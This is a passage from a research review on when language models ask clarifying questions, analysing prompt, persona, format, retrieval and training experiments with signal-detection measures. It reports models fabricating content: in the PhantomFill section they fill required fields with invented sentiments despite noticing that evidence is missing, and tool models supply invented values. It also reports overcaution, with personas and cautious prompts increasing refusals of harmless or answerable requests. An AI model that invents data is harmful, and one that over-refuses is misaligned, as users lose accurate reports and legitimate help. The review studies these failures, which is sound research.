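Claude Sonnet 3.5 comes closest to a pure change of threshold. Between Neutral and Moderate, a few sentences in the prompt raised the share of shortened issues on which it asked questions from about 19% to about 91%, and its unneeded questions rose from almost none to 24%. Its *d*′ was around 2 both times, so it could tell the two versions apart even under Neutral, where it missed four out of five needed questions. Claude Haiku 3.5 asked much less often, but its rate on the shortened issues also rose, from 3% to 34%, without any clear change in discrimination.

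The Strong prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4's rate of questions about shortened issues from 56% to 82% and cut its rate of unneeded questions from 8% to 3%. A lower threshold for asking can't explain both changes, because it would also increase questions about complete issues. Perhaps the stronger wording made the model examine each issue more carefully before deciding whether to ask.

The three-turn limit on counting questions may explain part of the improvement. Claude Sonnet 4 tends to explore the code first, so some of its questions may have come too late to count under Neutral but early enough under Strong. This could account for some of the extra questions about shortened issues, but not for the drop in unneeded questions.

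DeepSeek-V2 asked for clarification less often as the instructions encouraged it more strongly. It asked about 69% of the shortened issues under Neutral, 17% under Moderate and 6% under Strong. Neither cost nor uncertainty explains this decline, which the researchers call counterintuitive without offering a cause. The model's *d*′ also fell from 1.02 to 0.20, which looks like a loss of discrimination.

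But the fall in *d*′ may come from assuming that the evidence is equally spread out for complete and shortened issues. If only the threshold moves, a plot of *z*(hit rate) against *z*(false alarm rate) should form a straight line whose slope is the spread for complete issues divided by the spread for shortened ones. DeepSeek's three points lie almost exactly on a line with a slope of about 1.65, which would make the evidence for shortened issues about 0.6 times as spread out as the evidence for complete ones. That is plausible, since one model wrote all the shortened issues under one instruction, while many people wrote the originals.

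A measure that allows for this difference in spread gives DeepSeek a discrimination of about 1.0 under all three instructions. Three noisy points can't establish the slope, and fitting a line to them makes some of that agreement inevitable. Still, we can't conclude from these data that encouragement destroyed the model's discrimination. In practice, any remaining discrimination hardly helped the user, because under Strong the model asked questions about 6% of the shortened issues and 4% of the complete ones.

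Llama 3.1 70B roughly doubled its asking rate, from about 45% of all issues to 93%, but it did not measurably distinguish shortened issues from complete ones under any instruction. Part of the increase may come from following the instructions literally. An agent can rarely be "absolutely sure" that nothing is missing, so the Moderate and Strong instructions come close to requiring a question every time. The Neutral instruction left much more room to choose, but Llama still asked about complete issues as often as shortened ones.

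This is the experiment's best evidence of asking that doesn't depend on uncertainty, but it isn't conclusive. Even when required to ask questions, Llama solved only about 4% to 6% of the shortened issues. A model this weak might be almost as uncertain after reading a complete issue, so its questions could reflect its own uncertainty even if they don't reflect what the issue left out. Ruling this out would require a separate measure of the model's uncertainty about each issue.

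Qwen 3 Coder never asked a question, so its results can't be used to measure discrimination. For the experiment with compulsory questions, the researchers had to add a phase in which it could output only questions. It then asked an average of 6.0 per task, the most of any model, and by one measure its questions also obtained the most new information. The model could therefore form useful questions but didn't do so when it had a choice. Vijayvargiya and colleagues attribute this to the model rigidly following a non-interactive routine for this kind of task. If they are right, the routine overrides asking much as an instruction can, but it comes from training, and none of the three prompts overcame it.

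### How much the software test can show

A good score on this test is weaker evidence than a bad one, because a model could get a good score by relying on surface cues such as length or missing code. The complete setting also gave the agent a block of hints from the developers' discussion. Llama had the same cues and still didn't distinguish the two versions.

Naturally underspecified issues had more code, error messages, reproduction steps, outside links and unfinished sentences than the issues the researchers had shortened. A model that relies on missing code to recognize an incomplete issue would therefore miss many natural ones. The researchers avoided natural examples because these don't come with a verified complete version, which they needed to measure the effect of asking for clarification.

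The count of missed questions is also somewhat too high for models that code well. When Claude Sonnet 4 couldn't ask questions, it explored the code extensively and sometimes found enough information to solve a shortened issue. Some of the questions counted as missed were therefore probably unnecessary.

All six models date from 2024 or 2025, so the rates are a poor guide to how often current agents ask. The differences between the models may be more durable. Compared with Neutral, Strong made four models ask more often, made DeepSeek-V2 ask less often and had no effect on Qwen 3 Coder, so an average over the six would hide these differences.

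### Smaller prompt changes on newer models

Ta and colleagues tested two additions to the prompt on newer models, Qwen 3.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. The first, called one-shot, was a sample dialogue in which a user asks where the City-County Building is, the assistant asks which city, and the assistant answers once the user replies. It also included warnings against repeated questions and listing every possible meaning. The second, called explanation, described when to ask and when to answer, with good and bad examples.

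The effects were small. With the one-shot addition, Qwen asked an average of 0.95 questions per dialogue, down from 1.07, and found the user's intent in 69.3% of dialogues, down from 71.1%. With the explanation, it averaged 1.01 questions and found the intent in 71.5% of dialogues. Llama 4 Maverick barely changed with the explanation. Its average went from 1.63 questions to 1.60, and its success rate from 77.5% to 77.6%.

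The large drop to 1.07 questions in Llama's published one-shot result is probably a mistake in the table. The row has the same cost and penalty as Qwen's baseline and almost the same number of questions, and these figures don't add up to the total score beside them. The total score and success rate imply that Llama's combined cost and penalty went from 0.210 to 0.202, so it probably asked nearly as many questions as before.

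Ta and colleagues conclude that simple prompts can fundamentally alter a model's clarification policy. That seems too strong for changes this small, especially compared with Claude Sonnet 3.5's jump from 19% to 91%. One likely reason the changes are smaller is that their test already presents asking and answering as explicit options, so the models ask about once per dialogue without encouragement, whereas a coding agent without encouragement just starts coding.

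With the explanation, Qwen's penalty for useless questions and similar failures also fell, from 0.032 to 0.022, which suggests that its questions were slightly better. But every request in the test is ambiguous, so no first question is unneeded and discrimination can't be calculated.

Gupta and Tanwisuth tested more recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, using system prompts at three levels of precision. The vague prompts about clarification recommended care with unclear requests, the explicit ones stated when to ask, and the most detailed ones also covered what to do in doubtful cases. Across all eight families of prompts, the share of responses labelled as clarification was 34.4%, 33.1% and 35.1%, from the least to the most precise level. More precise prompts steadily increased refusals but had no such effect on clarification.

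That average covers prompts about refusing, answering and ignoring instructions in quoted text, so it can't show whether a precise rule about asking works better than a vague one. Several prompts in the other families also tell the model to ask when something important is missing, so the rise of about 15 percentage points under the clarification prompts probably underestimates the effect of such an instruction.

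### Rewordings that keep the meaning

A paraphrase changes neither cost nor uncertainty, so a large effect from one is stronger evidence against anchoring than the effect of an instruction such as Strong.

*Read and Ignore* (2026) placed small models in simulated public services without giving them a specific task, then reworded the prompt without changing its meaning. In the education scenario, Qwen2.5-7B stated that it needed an instruction in 60% of runs under the original wording, in none under one rewording and in all of them under another. Each figure comes from only ten runs, but if wording made no difference, a split of ten against zero would occur about once in 90,000 comparisons, so the difference between the two rewordings is very unlikely to be noise.

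The result is only indirectly about ordinary clarification, because saying that an instruction is needed isn't necessarily asking a user a question, and these agents had no user's request to interpret. The model is also small and old. Still, the result shows that a harmless-looking rewording can move a related behaviour from never occurring to always occurring, so a study that tests a single wording could report either extreme.

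Wording mattered less in *SCICONVBENCH* (2026), a test of multi-turn clarification in computational science. The researchers ran Gemini 2.5 Pro on 80 cases with three versions of the system prompt, which differed in wording, instruction order and the role they gave the model (one called it a "Specification Engineer"). They attribute the main gap in their results to the underspecified tasks rather than the phrasing of the prompt.

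All three versions told the model what to do about missing information. One told it to ask for one clarification at a time until no information was missing. Paraphrasing may have less effect when the prompt explicitly tells the model to ask than when the model has to infer whether asking is appropriate. Two studies with different models and tasks are too few to establish this, but it would be easy to test by running both types of prompt on the same requests.

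### Prompts that encourage caution

Instructions to withhold an answer often make models more willing to abstain in general. In *Dr. No* (2026), a system prompt telling models to decline unanswerable questions about images substantially improved their handling of those questions, but their accuracy on answerable ones collapsed. Average accuracy rose on a second set of image questions, though the researchers think a general shift towards caution caused the gain.

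Robot agents showed the reverse problem in *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), where two models abstained in only 18.2% and 15.4% of cases under the default prompt. Adding an explicit abstention policy, examples of when to abstain, or both raised those rates substantially, but many failures remained. Neither study isolates clarifying questions, so the results may not apply to them. The results do show why a higher asking rate after a cautious prompt is weak evidence of better judgment.

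A user's wording can have a similar effect on abstention. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) argues that uncertainty in a user's prompt leads models to abstain even on problems they can solve. If the same is true of clarification, a polite "I'm not sure how to put this" could trigger a clarifying question even when the request that follows is clear.

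### Users who want to be consulted

A user can also say how much interruption they want. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer on behalf of users with different habits and preferences. On tasks that required an action, agents asked a question 78% of the time when the user wanted to review things first, and 16% of the time when the user told them to act.

The 78% mostly measures compliance with a request for approval, because most questions in the review cases only sought confirmation. An agent can learn to ask "Shall I go ahead?" whenever a user asks to be consulted, without estimating what it doesn't know. Asking more often in these cases still seems sensible, since a user who wants to review the work will mind questions less than one who says to go ahead.

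Questions about missing information were much rarer. On information tasks, where users omitted the most requirements, GPT-6 Astra asked in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while no other model exceeded 5%. Of the 609 questions asked by all the agents, 24% were about something the user had left out, 53% were about something the user had already stated, and 23% were about no requirement at all. When a question on an information task was about an omitted requirement, the agent eventually met that requirement in only 10 of 33 cases.

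These figures show that current agents respond strongly to a stated preference about interruption, but not whether the questions they still ask when told to act are the most valuable ones. To find out, the researchers would have to compare the 16% with the cases where the agents didn't ask, and check which group had more at stake or more left to guess.

### Personas with rules about asking

A persona is a role or character that a developer assigns to the model in the system prompt. It might affect how readily the model asks questions. A model playing a legal adviser has more reason to check details than one playing a pub quiz partner, and a model playing a journalist may ask questions just because journalists do.

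Zhang, You and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct measurement in *R²A*. They gave Qwen3-8B the role of a "seasoned professional" accountable for final outcomes, and tested it on dialogues in which the right next step was either to ask or to answer. Its asking rate rose from 71.0% to 82.2% on the 4,080 dialogues that called for a question, and from 27.0% to 45.5% on the 2,040 that didn't.

By this report's calculation, *d*′ fell from about 1.16 to 1.04, while the criterion moved much further, from about 0.03 to −0.41 (lower values mean more willingness to ask). The persona thus mostly made the model more willing to ask in general, and it asked many more unneeded questions as a result.

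This change cannot be credited to the role itself, because the persona also contained an explicit rule to ask for any missing information before starting work and otherwise to proceed. It also included a statement that a wrong or misleading result was unacceptable but being briefly less agreeable was fine, which makes mistakes seem more serious and questions less so. The experiment never tested the professional identity separately from these instructions, which could easily account for the whole change, given how strongly such instructions affected Claude Sonnet 3.5.

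The same persona also affected which question the model chose. When the model had to identify the missing fact in a mathematics problem, its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 53.1%. On logic problems, its accuracy fell slightly, from 17.9% to 15.8%. A change in the threshold for asking can't explain the gain in mathematics, because choosing the right fact is a different skill from deciding whether to ask. The instruction to look for missing information may have helped the model approach the problem differently.

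Zhang and colleagues then wrote 164 variants that kept the professional role but changed the strength of its rules. They scored these and the original persona on 672 questions. The score averaged three behaviours: asking when information was missing, declining what couldn't be done and challenging false premises. Variants that did these things more often when needed generally also did them more often when not needed. Behaviour varied widely even though the role stayed the same, which is another reason to suspect that the rules matter more than the role.

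### What a role changes without such rules

No known study measures how often a model asks clarifying questions when given a role but no rules about asking. Research on other behaviours shows that roles can affect them, but it gives no single prediction for clarification.

Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, assigned seven models the roles of eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and Michael Scott. At the start of a conversation, models with a persona were more likely than the same models without one to comply with harmful requests and to refuse harmless ones. The personas therefore made the models worse at telling the two apart, since a change in how readily the models refused requests overall would have moved both refusal rates in the same direction. If personas affected clarification-seeking in the same way, models would skip more necessary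 questions and ask more unnecessary ones.

These effects faded over conversations of more than 100 exchanges. The models gradually lost their assigned personalities, especially when users gave them practical tasks, and their refusal rate for harmful requests moved back towards its level without a persona. A role's effect on the first reply may therefore be a poor guide to its effect late in a long conversation.

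Roles also change the style of a reply. *Inform, Coach, Relate, Listen* (2026) gave models different ways of supporting caregivers. The relating and listening roles increased pronoun use across models, and coaching generally reduced emotional language. The main patterns held after the researchers controlled for reply length. Style changes like these could easily come with more questions, but a listener's "How have you been coping?" isn't a request for information needed to complete a task. Neither are a Socratic tutor's questions, which are meant to make the student think. A count of question marks could therefore rise sharply in either role even if the model asked no clarifying questions.

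A proper test would compare a role that changes how disruptive it is to ask a question with a role that doesn't. Suppose the task is again "List top customers". In the first role, the model is a night assistant who has to wake the manager to ask anything. In the second, it is an assistant who used to teach geography. In a control prompt of similar length, it is just an assistant. None of the three prompts includes an instruction about whether to ask questions, and each is tested on clear and underspecified versions of the same tasks.

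If a model decides whether to ask based on its uncertainty and the burden a question puts on the user, the night assistant should ask less often than the control but keep asking about the requests with the most at stake or the most doubt. The former teacher should ask about as often as the control. If the teaching background changes the asking rate as much as the sleeping manager does, something else about the role is affecting the rate. A journalist could serve as a fourth role, since the job is associated with questions but doesn't make them less of a burden on the user. If the journalist asks more often than the control about both clear and underspecified requests, that would suggest the model is imitating a character.

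The neutral role also must not change what the request means, so a former accountant would be a bad choice. Researchers could check for this by comparing the rankings the model chooses under each role when it can't ask for clarification.

The test should use several night workers and several unrelated hobbies or former jobs, because even an innocent rewording changed Qwen2.5-7B's behaviour considerably. This would show whether a difference comes from the burden of asking or just from the wording of one sentence. The test should also measure asking at the start and late in a long conversation, since a persona can fade. With 250 clear and 250 underspecified requests per role, it could detect a change in *d*′ of roughly 0.5, but it would need more requests to detect a change as small as the drop from 1.16 to 1.04 under the professional persona.

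## Experiments that change the task format or the supplied context

Su and Cardie gave ten models two tasks using the same 1,000 short factual questions from the AmbigQA dataset. In one task, the models answered the questions, and a judge model recorded whether each reply contained a clarifying question. In the other, the models had to say whether each question was ambiguous. Annotators had marked 575 of the questions as ambiguous and 425 as clear, and had rewritten the ambiguous ones into 2,460 versions with a single reading each.

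Eight of the ten models classified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous. When answering those questions, even the model that asked for clarification most often did so on only 4.9% of them. Su and Cardie describe this gap as "knowing but not showing". All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may ask at quite different rates.

### How much the models recognise

A model can score well on ambiguous questions by calling most questions ambiguous. Qwen2.5-14B called 69.7% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but also 68.2% of the clear ones. The table shows both rates for each model (in percent), the discrimination (*d*′) calculated from them, and how often the model asked a clarifying question when it had to answer. The models saw no supporting passages except in the column that mentions them.

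| | Ambiguous questions called ambiguous | Clear questions called ambiguous | *d*′ | *d*′ with passages | Asked on ambiguous | Asked on clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 51.8 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 80.3 | 61.9 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4 | 15.0 | 5.9 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2 | 60.5 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.3 | 49.2 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
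| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.2 | 41.4 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8 | 30.4 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7 | 61.6 | 0.19 | 0.63 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 68.2 | 0.04 | 0.42 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0 | 63.3 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

Most of the models' apparent knowledge of ambiguity is a bias towards the label "ambiguous". GPT-4o and GPT-4 discriminate between ambiguous and unambiguous questions about equally well, although GPT-4o recognised 80.3% of the ambiguous questions and GPT-4 recognised 15.0%. The difference arises because GPT-4 had a much stricter threshold for using the label. Without passages, no model has a *d*′ above 0.65, and the three lowest values could be due to chance.

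The judging prompt probably encouraged the bias, because it counted a question as ambiguous if it could refer to different entities, time periods or contexts, as many short questions can. Some of the false alarms may also be correct, because a model can think of a reading that the annotators missed. This is less likely to explain most of the false alarms, because GPT-4.1 still called 52.2% of the rewritten questions ambiguous, even though people wrote them to have one reading.

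A model can label a question correctly but identify a different ambiguity from the one people noticed. Su and Cardie sorted the models' explanations by type of ambiguity. The models pointed to several things sharing a name more often than humans did, and less often to unclear scope, as in "Where did fighting happen in WWI?"

### From labels to questions

The models that asked most were not the ones that recognised ambiguity best. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification on about 28 of the 575 ambiguous questions and 23 of the 425 clear ones, so its requests had no useful relation to whether a question was ambiguous. It also hardly separated the two kinds when judging them, so "knowing but not showing" is a poor description of this model.

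Claude 3.5 Sonnet fits the description better. It asked for clarification on about 13 ambiguous questions and one clear one, which gives a *d*′ of roughly 0.7 after the usual correction for small counts, compared with 0.63 for labelling. The first figure is very imprecise because it depends on a single unneeded question, but the two are compatible with a model that uses the same modest evidence in both tasks and has a far higher threshold for asking than for labelling.

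The seven models that asked least give some support to this reading. Together they asked for clarification roughly 18 times on ambiguous questions and once on clear ones. With counts this low, the judge model's errors are a concern, though random errors should have affected both kinds of question. The models may also have asked about the same few questions, so the 19 requests may not be independent evidence.

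A model can reasonably have a higher threshold for asking a clarifying question than for calling a question ambiguous, because only asking delays the user's answer. The gap between 75.5% and 0.3% for GPT-4.1 therefore combines a change of task with a change in the consequence for the user, so it can't show that the model's questions are unrelated to its uncertainty.

It also can't show that the model noticed the ambiguity while answering. The judging prompt tells the model to look for and list other readings, and the model may do this only when told to. A result from Su and Cardie also suggests this. They reran the answering task with a setting named "refuse if ambiguous", and GPT-4o's accuracy on ambiguous questions stayed at about 53%. If the setting told the model what its name suggests, GPT-4o can't have refused most of the questions it elsewhere called ambiguous, because its accuracy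 would have collapsed. Measurements inside a network can test more directly whether a model registers ambiguity as it answers.

### Retrieved passages

Many products search for relevant text and put it in the prompt before the model replies, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. When Su and Cardie added Wikipedia passages this way, the ten models asked fewer clarifying questions. The published rates imply that the total across all ten fell from about 70 to 26 on the ambiguous items and from about 37 to 3 on the clear ones.

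The passages might have reduced some of the models' uncertainty, or the models might have treated the presence of a passage, whatever it contained, as a sign that the question could be answered. Su and Cardie favour the second explanation because passages made the models better at recognising clear questions but not ambiguous ones.

The paper's own labelling results suggest that passages did more than push models towards the label "clear". If that were their only effect, correct labels on ambiguous questions should have fallen about as much as correct labels on clear questions rose. On average, correct labels fell by 2.8 percentage points on ambiguous questions and rose by 10.9 on clear ones. Nine of the ten models got better at telling the two apart. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, *d*′, a measure of this ability, rose from 0.19 to 0.63. With passages, the model also asked for clarification on about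 14 ambiguous questions and two clear ones, whereas without them it had asked about equally often on both.

The results for the rewritten questions are even harder to explain by the mere presence of passages. Seven of the ten models called these questions ambiguous more often when given passages. The models probably saw the passages for the original ambiguous questions, which would have covered the readings that the rewrites ruled out. If so, the models were reacting to what the passages contained, but not sensibly, since a question with one reading doesn't become ambiguous because a passage mentions another.

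Missing factual knowledge probably explains many of the clarifying questions that disappeared from the clear items. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5-14B had asked nearly all of them, and passages raised their accuracy on clear items from 46.4% to 65.9% and from 33.9% to 62.4%, respectively. Missing knowledge can't be the only cause, because Qwen2.5-7B lacked even more of the answers and never asked for clarification on a clear item. The drop on ambiguous items is harder to justify, because an encyclopedia can list every actress who played Annie without showing which film the user has in mind.

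Research on abstention partly supports both explanations. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, found that supplying passages reduced the abstention rate from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. They suggest that any added text may raise a model's confidence. The models often answered wrongly when the passages were insufficient. But they also answered correctly in 35–62% of such cases, sometimes because a passage filled a gap in the model's existing knowledge, so some of the drop in abstention was warranted.

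A paired design better isolates the effect of the passages' content. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) gave three small models the same questions with different sets of five passages. One set was on topic but lacked the answer. In another, Setiawan had edited one passage to support a wrong answer, for example by replacing the singer Tami Lynn with Anne Archer. When told to abstain if the passages were insufficient, the models answered at most 3% of questions with the first set and 41.6% with the second. Because both sets contained five passages, the difference can't be explained by the presence of passages alone, but it can be explained by a passage that seems to contain the answer.

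These models were told to answer only from the passages and had a field for recording that they abstained, which may be why they abstained so much more than the models in Joren and colleagues' study. Neither study counted clarifying questions. To test competing explanations for when models ask them, a researcher could give a model the question "Who played Annie?" with passages about one film, about all three films or about an unrelated subject. If the mere presence of passages discourages asking, the model should ask less in all three cases than it does with no passages. If the model looks for competing readings, it should ask most when it sees passages about all three films.

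### Forms that require an answer

Software often needs a model's reply in a fixed structure such as JSON, a text format made of named fields. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested how this requirement affects whether models report that they lack evidence. The models received a social media post with its counts of likes and replies, but not the replies themselves, and had to describe the public's reaction. They answered in prose, in JSON where every field allowed an "insufficient evidence" or empty value, or in JSON where every field required a real value. The table gives the percentage of replies that invented a reaction.

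| | Prose | JSON with a way out | JSON with required values |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |

The JSON format itself made little difference to these four models. When the option to avoid answering was removed, GPT-5.5 went from never inventing a reaction to always inventing one, while Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to fill in the form.

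A second test shows that GPT-5.5 still detected what was missing. Given a support ticket for a call that nobody had transcribed, it had to fill in a required field for the customer's mood by choosing from a fixed list. It invented a value every time, typically "frustrated". In the same reply, it wrote in a free-text field for a quotation that no quote was available. This fits an override, caused here by the form rather than by an instruction such as "never ask the user questions".

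An instruction to be honest could also fail when the form required a value. Telling models not to infer sentiment reduced how often they invented it in prose from 39% to 4%, but it had no effect on four of the six models tested when a value was required. Those four invented a sentiment in 100% of trials both with and without the instruction, so a large effect is unlikely, although each model had only ten trials.

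Small open models behaved differently when Usman forced five of them to produce valid JSON in which "insufficient evidence" was always available. They never used it for the fields that described the reaction. Usman interprets this as the models declining an option they had noticed, because two of them used it in a less important field. But all five also invented reactions in at least 82% of their prose replies, so a simpler explanation is that they mostly didn't recognise that the evidence was missing.

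*PhantomFill* measures abstention, so the same forms might affect clarifying questions differently. In the ticket test, Claude Opus 4.8 ignored the required form and returned valid JSON of its own design, with a status of "insufficient data" and a reason. A model might return a clarifying question in the same way, and a program could then pass it to the user.

### Tool calls with a missing value

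A tool call also has required fields, but the model can usually write to the user instead of making the call. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration is the Bottleneck*, tested 26 models on 200 conversations in which the user leaves out a value that a tool needs, for example by saying "fill up my car" without giving an amount of fuel. GPT-5 asked a question in 97.5% of these conversations, Gemini 3 Pro in 85.0% and GPT-5.4 in 44.0%.

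Several models built for tool use rarely asked for clarification. The rate was 8.5% for xLAM-2-70b and 0.5% for Hammer-2.1-7B. Models that don't ask may call the tool with an invented value such as "my_token". A wrong guess has little effect on the score, because the user supplies the missing value on the next turn anyway and scoring mostly depends on the final state. xLAM-2-70b therefore still passed 74.5% of the conversations, though the same guess could be expensive in a real booking system.

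These asking rates are rough measurements. A question at any point in the conversation counts, even if it concerns something else, but a question in the same message as a tool call doesn't. Zhao and colleagues also don't report how often the models asked when nothing was missing, so GPT-5 could have asked almost only when something was missing, or in almost every conversation.

The same model can ask at very different rates in different kinds of tool test. xLAM-2-8b asked in 19.5% of the conversations with a missing value, but in simulated customer service, where the customer held back information until asked, it asked in all 36 of the relevant tasks. The higher rate could come from a tendency to keep talking without acting, rather than from an ability that a live customer brings out and the other format hides. xLAM-2-8b never got as far as changing a booking or an order in the customer-service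 test, and it passed only 3.6% of the relevant shop tasks.

Preventing models from guessing didn't reliably make them ask questions. Zhao and colleagues withdrew a suspicious tool call and told the model not to call a tool on that turn. The rate of asking rose from 0.5% to 3.0% for Hammer-2.1-7B and from 84.0% to 86.0% for Qwen3-8B. This is a weak test because the intervention often came on a turn where calling a tool was correct.

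### Multiple choice and longer exchanges

In the MT-InfoSeek logic problems, Huang and colleagues had models choose how many facts they lacked, from zero to four or "not sure". Every problem lacked at least one fact, and the models chose zero for only 0.6% of them. This low rate may not mean that models easily recognise missing information when the format raises the possibility, because a model that never chose zero would have done even better without reading the problems. The AmbigQA labels pose the same difficulty, but here there are no clear questions to reveal it.

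The number of missing facts that models chose is more informative. When two facts were missing, they guessed too low over four times as often as too high, although the options were evenly balanced around two. They were also poor at choosing which facts to ask for, and no model picked exactly the right pair in more than 40% of those problems. Telling models how many facts they needed helped only modestly.

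In logic, mathematics, gene regulation and medicine, models that could ask one question at a time often stopped before they had enough information. In logic and gene regulation, models usually learned more when they spread a fixed number of questions over several turns than when they asked them together. But in some of the mathematics problems, a limit of one question per turn made models stop early and guess.

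A model that underestimates how much information is missing, and therefore its own uncertainty, can ask too few questions even if its threshold for asking is not high. Counting the questions it failed to ask can't distinguish this underestimate from a high threshold, and an instruction to ask more would address only the threshold.

### Reasoning before the reply

Step-by-step reasoning might help a model notice a gap in a request, or it might lead the model to settle on one reading. In *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025) tested its effect in a building game where an "architect" describes a structure and a "builder" who can't see the plan places coloured blocks. They took 100 dialogues between people, stopped them at points where an instruction was ambiguous or the human builder had asked a question, and had language models continue as the builder.

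Llama 2 13B asked 276 questions with the standard prompt, 303 when told to think step by step and 327 when it also saw a worked example. The last figure doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the builder in the example notices that "the blue block" could mean any of three blocks and concludes that it must ask. Only the rise from 276 to 303 comes from the instruction to think. The standard prompt already told the builder to include a question if anything was potentially unclear and gave it a "question" field to fill, so the counts were high from the start.

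The evidence that reasoning made the questions more relevant is weak. For phrases that could refer to more than one object in the game, such as "the red end", Llama 2 asked no relevant questions normally, one with the instruction and three with the example. Madge and colleagues also found more questions from models that they class as reasoning models, but these include Llama 3.3 70B, which is much larger than Llama 2 13B and isn't trained to reason at length as DeepSeek-R1 is. The small Llama 3.2 3B asked 278 questions, about as many as Llama 2.

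The human builders asked about none of those phrases. They usually placed the blocks and then checked with a question such as "like that?". A misplaced block is easy to remove, so acting first makes sense even for a builder who is quite unsure. A model that asks more than people do therefore isn't necessarily better at the game.

By contrast, *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026), a newer test of programming requests, found that turning on a model's thinking mode improved its code but didn't make it ask more questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked slightly fewer with thinking on, and fell further short of the number needed. Thinking may have reinforced the interpretation the model had already chosen. Neither study measured how unsure the models were after reasoning, so it is unclear whether reasoning changed their uncertainty or their threshold for asking. Training a model to reason is a separate intervention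 and could have a different effect.

### Format changes that leave the costs alone

The Strong instruction for software agents suggests that a wrong guess would do more harm, but a switch from prose to JSON doesn't. Changing the format, like paraphrasing, can therefore be a clearer test of anchoring than encouraging the model to ask questions.

Changing the format or context is a sharper test of clarification-seeking only if asking stays as easy as before. A required field can make it impossible to ask a question, and a reply that breaks the required format may crash the program that reads it. Retrieved passages don't change the consequences of a mistake, but they can change the model's uncertainty. Having the model judge a question instead of answering it changes the purpose of its output. The cleanest comparison in these studies is between prose and JSON with an option to abstain, where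 GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 stayed fairly stable. But every post in that comparison lacked the necessary evidence, and the option was to abstain rather than ask for clarification.

The same comparison would work for clarifying questions. The model would get clear and underspecified versions of each request, once in prose and once in JSON with an optional question field like the one in the building game. In both formats, the software would show the user any question immediately. If the model asked less often in JSON but still asked mainly about underspecified requests, its threshold for asking would depend on something other than the burden of a question or the consequences of a mistake. If it asked about clear and underspecified requests equally often in JSON, the format would have stopped its questions from depending on missing information, an effect that neither a busy user nor a mistake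 with minor consequences could explain.

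## Experiments that change the training reward

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers inside its network, so it can raise or lower how often the model asks questions under many prompts at once. It could also break a link between uncertainty and asking, or create one that wasn't there before. Changing a prompt or an answer format doesn't change the weights, so a model that stops asking questions under one prompt can start again under the next.

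### What one comparison does to a model

Single-turn preference training relies on raters who pick the better of two replies without seeing how the conversation continues. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, devised a widely used way to train on these choices, usually called DPO. For each pair of replies, training adjusts the weights to lower this loss:

loss = −log σ(β·log[π(*w*)/π₀(*w*)] − β·log[π(*l*)/π₀(*l*)])

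Here *w* is the winning reply and *l* is the losing one. π(*w*) is the probability the model now gives the winner, and π₀(*w*) is the probability given by a copy frozen before this training. The first logarithm is positive if training has made the winner more likely, and the second is negative if training has made the loser less likely. Their difference measures how far the model has moved toward the rater's preference. The constant β sets how much movement is enough, and a larger β keeps the model closer to the frozen copy. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns the result into a number between 0 and 1, and the loss is small when that number is close to 1.

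Suppose a pair has a preferred answer and a rejected question, and β is 0.1. Before training, the model's probabilities match its copy's, so both logarithms are 0, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the answer and cuts the probability of the question to a tenth of its original value, the loss falls to 0.55.

The formula includes neither the user's next message nor the model's uncertainty about what the user wants, so these can affect training only through the rater's choice. If raters usually choose other responses over clarifying questions, training makes similar questions less likely, even on requests where a question would have helped.

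The rate of asking can fall sharply even if raters only mildly prefer answers. The derivation by Rafailov and colleagues implies that, if training fitted the raters perfectly, it would multiply the odds of asking by (*q*/(1 − *q*))^(1/β), where *q* is the share of comparisons in which raters choose the question. With *q* at 40% and β at 0.1, the odds fall to 1.7% of their old value. A model that asked for clarification on 80% of underspecified requests and 20% of clear ones would end up asking on about 6.5% and 0.4%.

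That model would have a higher threshold for asking and would nearly stop asking, but its discrimination would be unchanged. The odds of a question would still be 16 times as high on an underspecified request as on a clear one. This assumes that raters dislike questions equally on both kinds of request. Real training also stops short of this limit, and a model that learns from a limited number of pairs may learn a cruder rule, such as avoiding all replies that end in a question mark.

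### Ten users who mean three things

Suppose ten users each type "List top customers". Five want them ranked by revenue, three by number of orders and two by profit. A model that ranks by revenue gives five users the list they want, but it can give all ten the right list if it first asks which measure they mean.

If the same ten people compare the revenue list with the clarifying question without continuing the conversation, the five who meant revenue choose the list. Perhaps two of the others also choose it because it looks finished. Seven of the ten then prefer the list, so training makes the model less likely to ask the question.

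If the ten people could see how each conversation ended, asking the question would satisfy all ten, while the list would satisfy five. The result also depends on whether the model can act on the answer. If it has no profit figures, asking satisfies eight people, which is still more than the list does. If it has only revenue figures, asking satisfies five, the same as the list, and wastes everyone's time.

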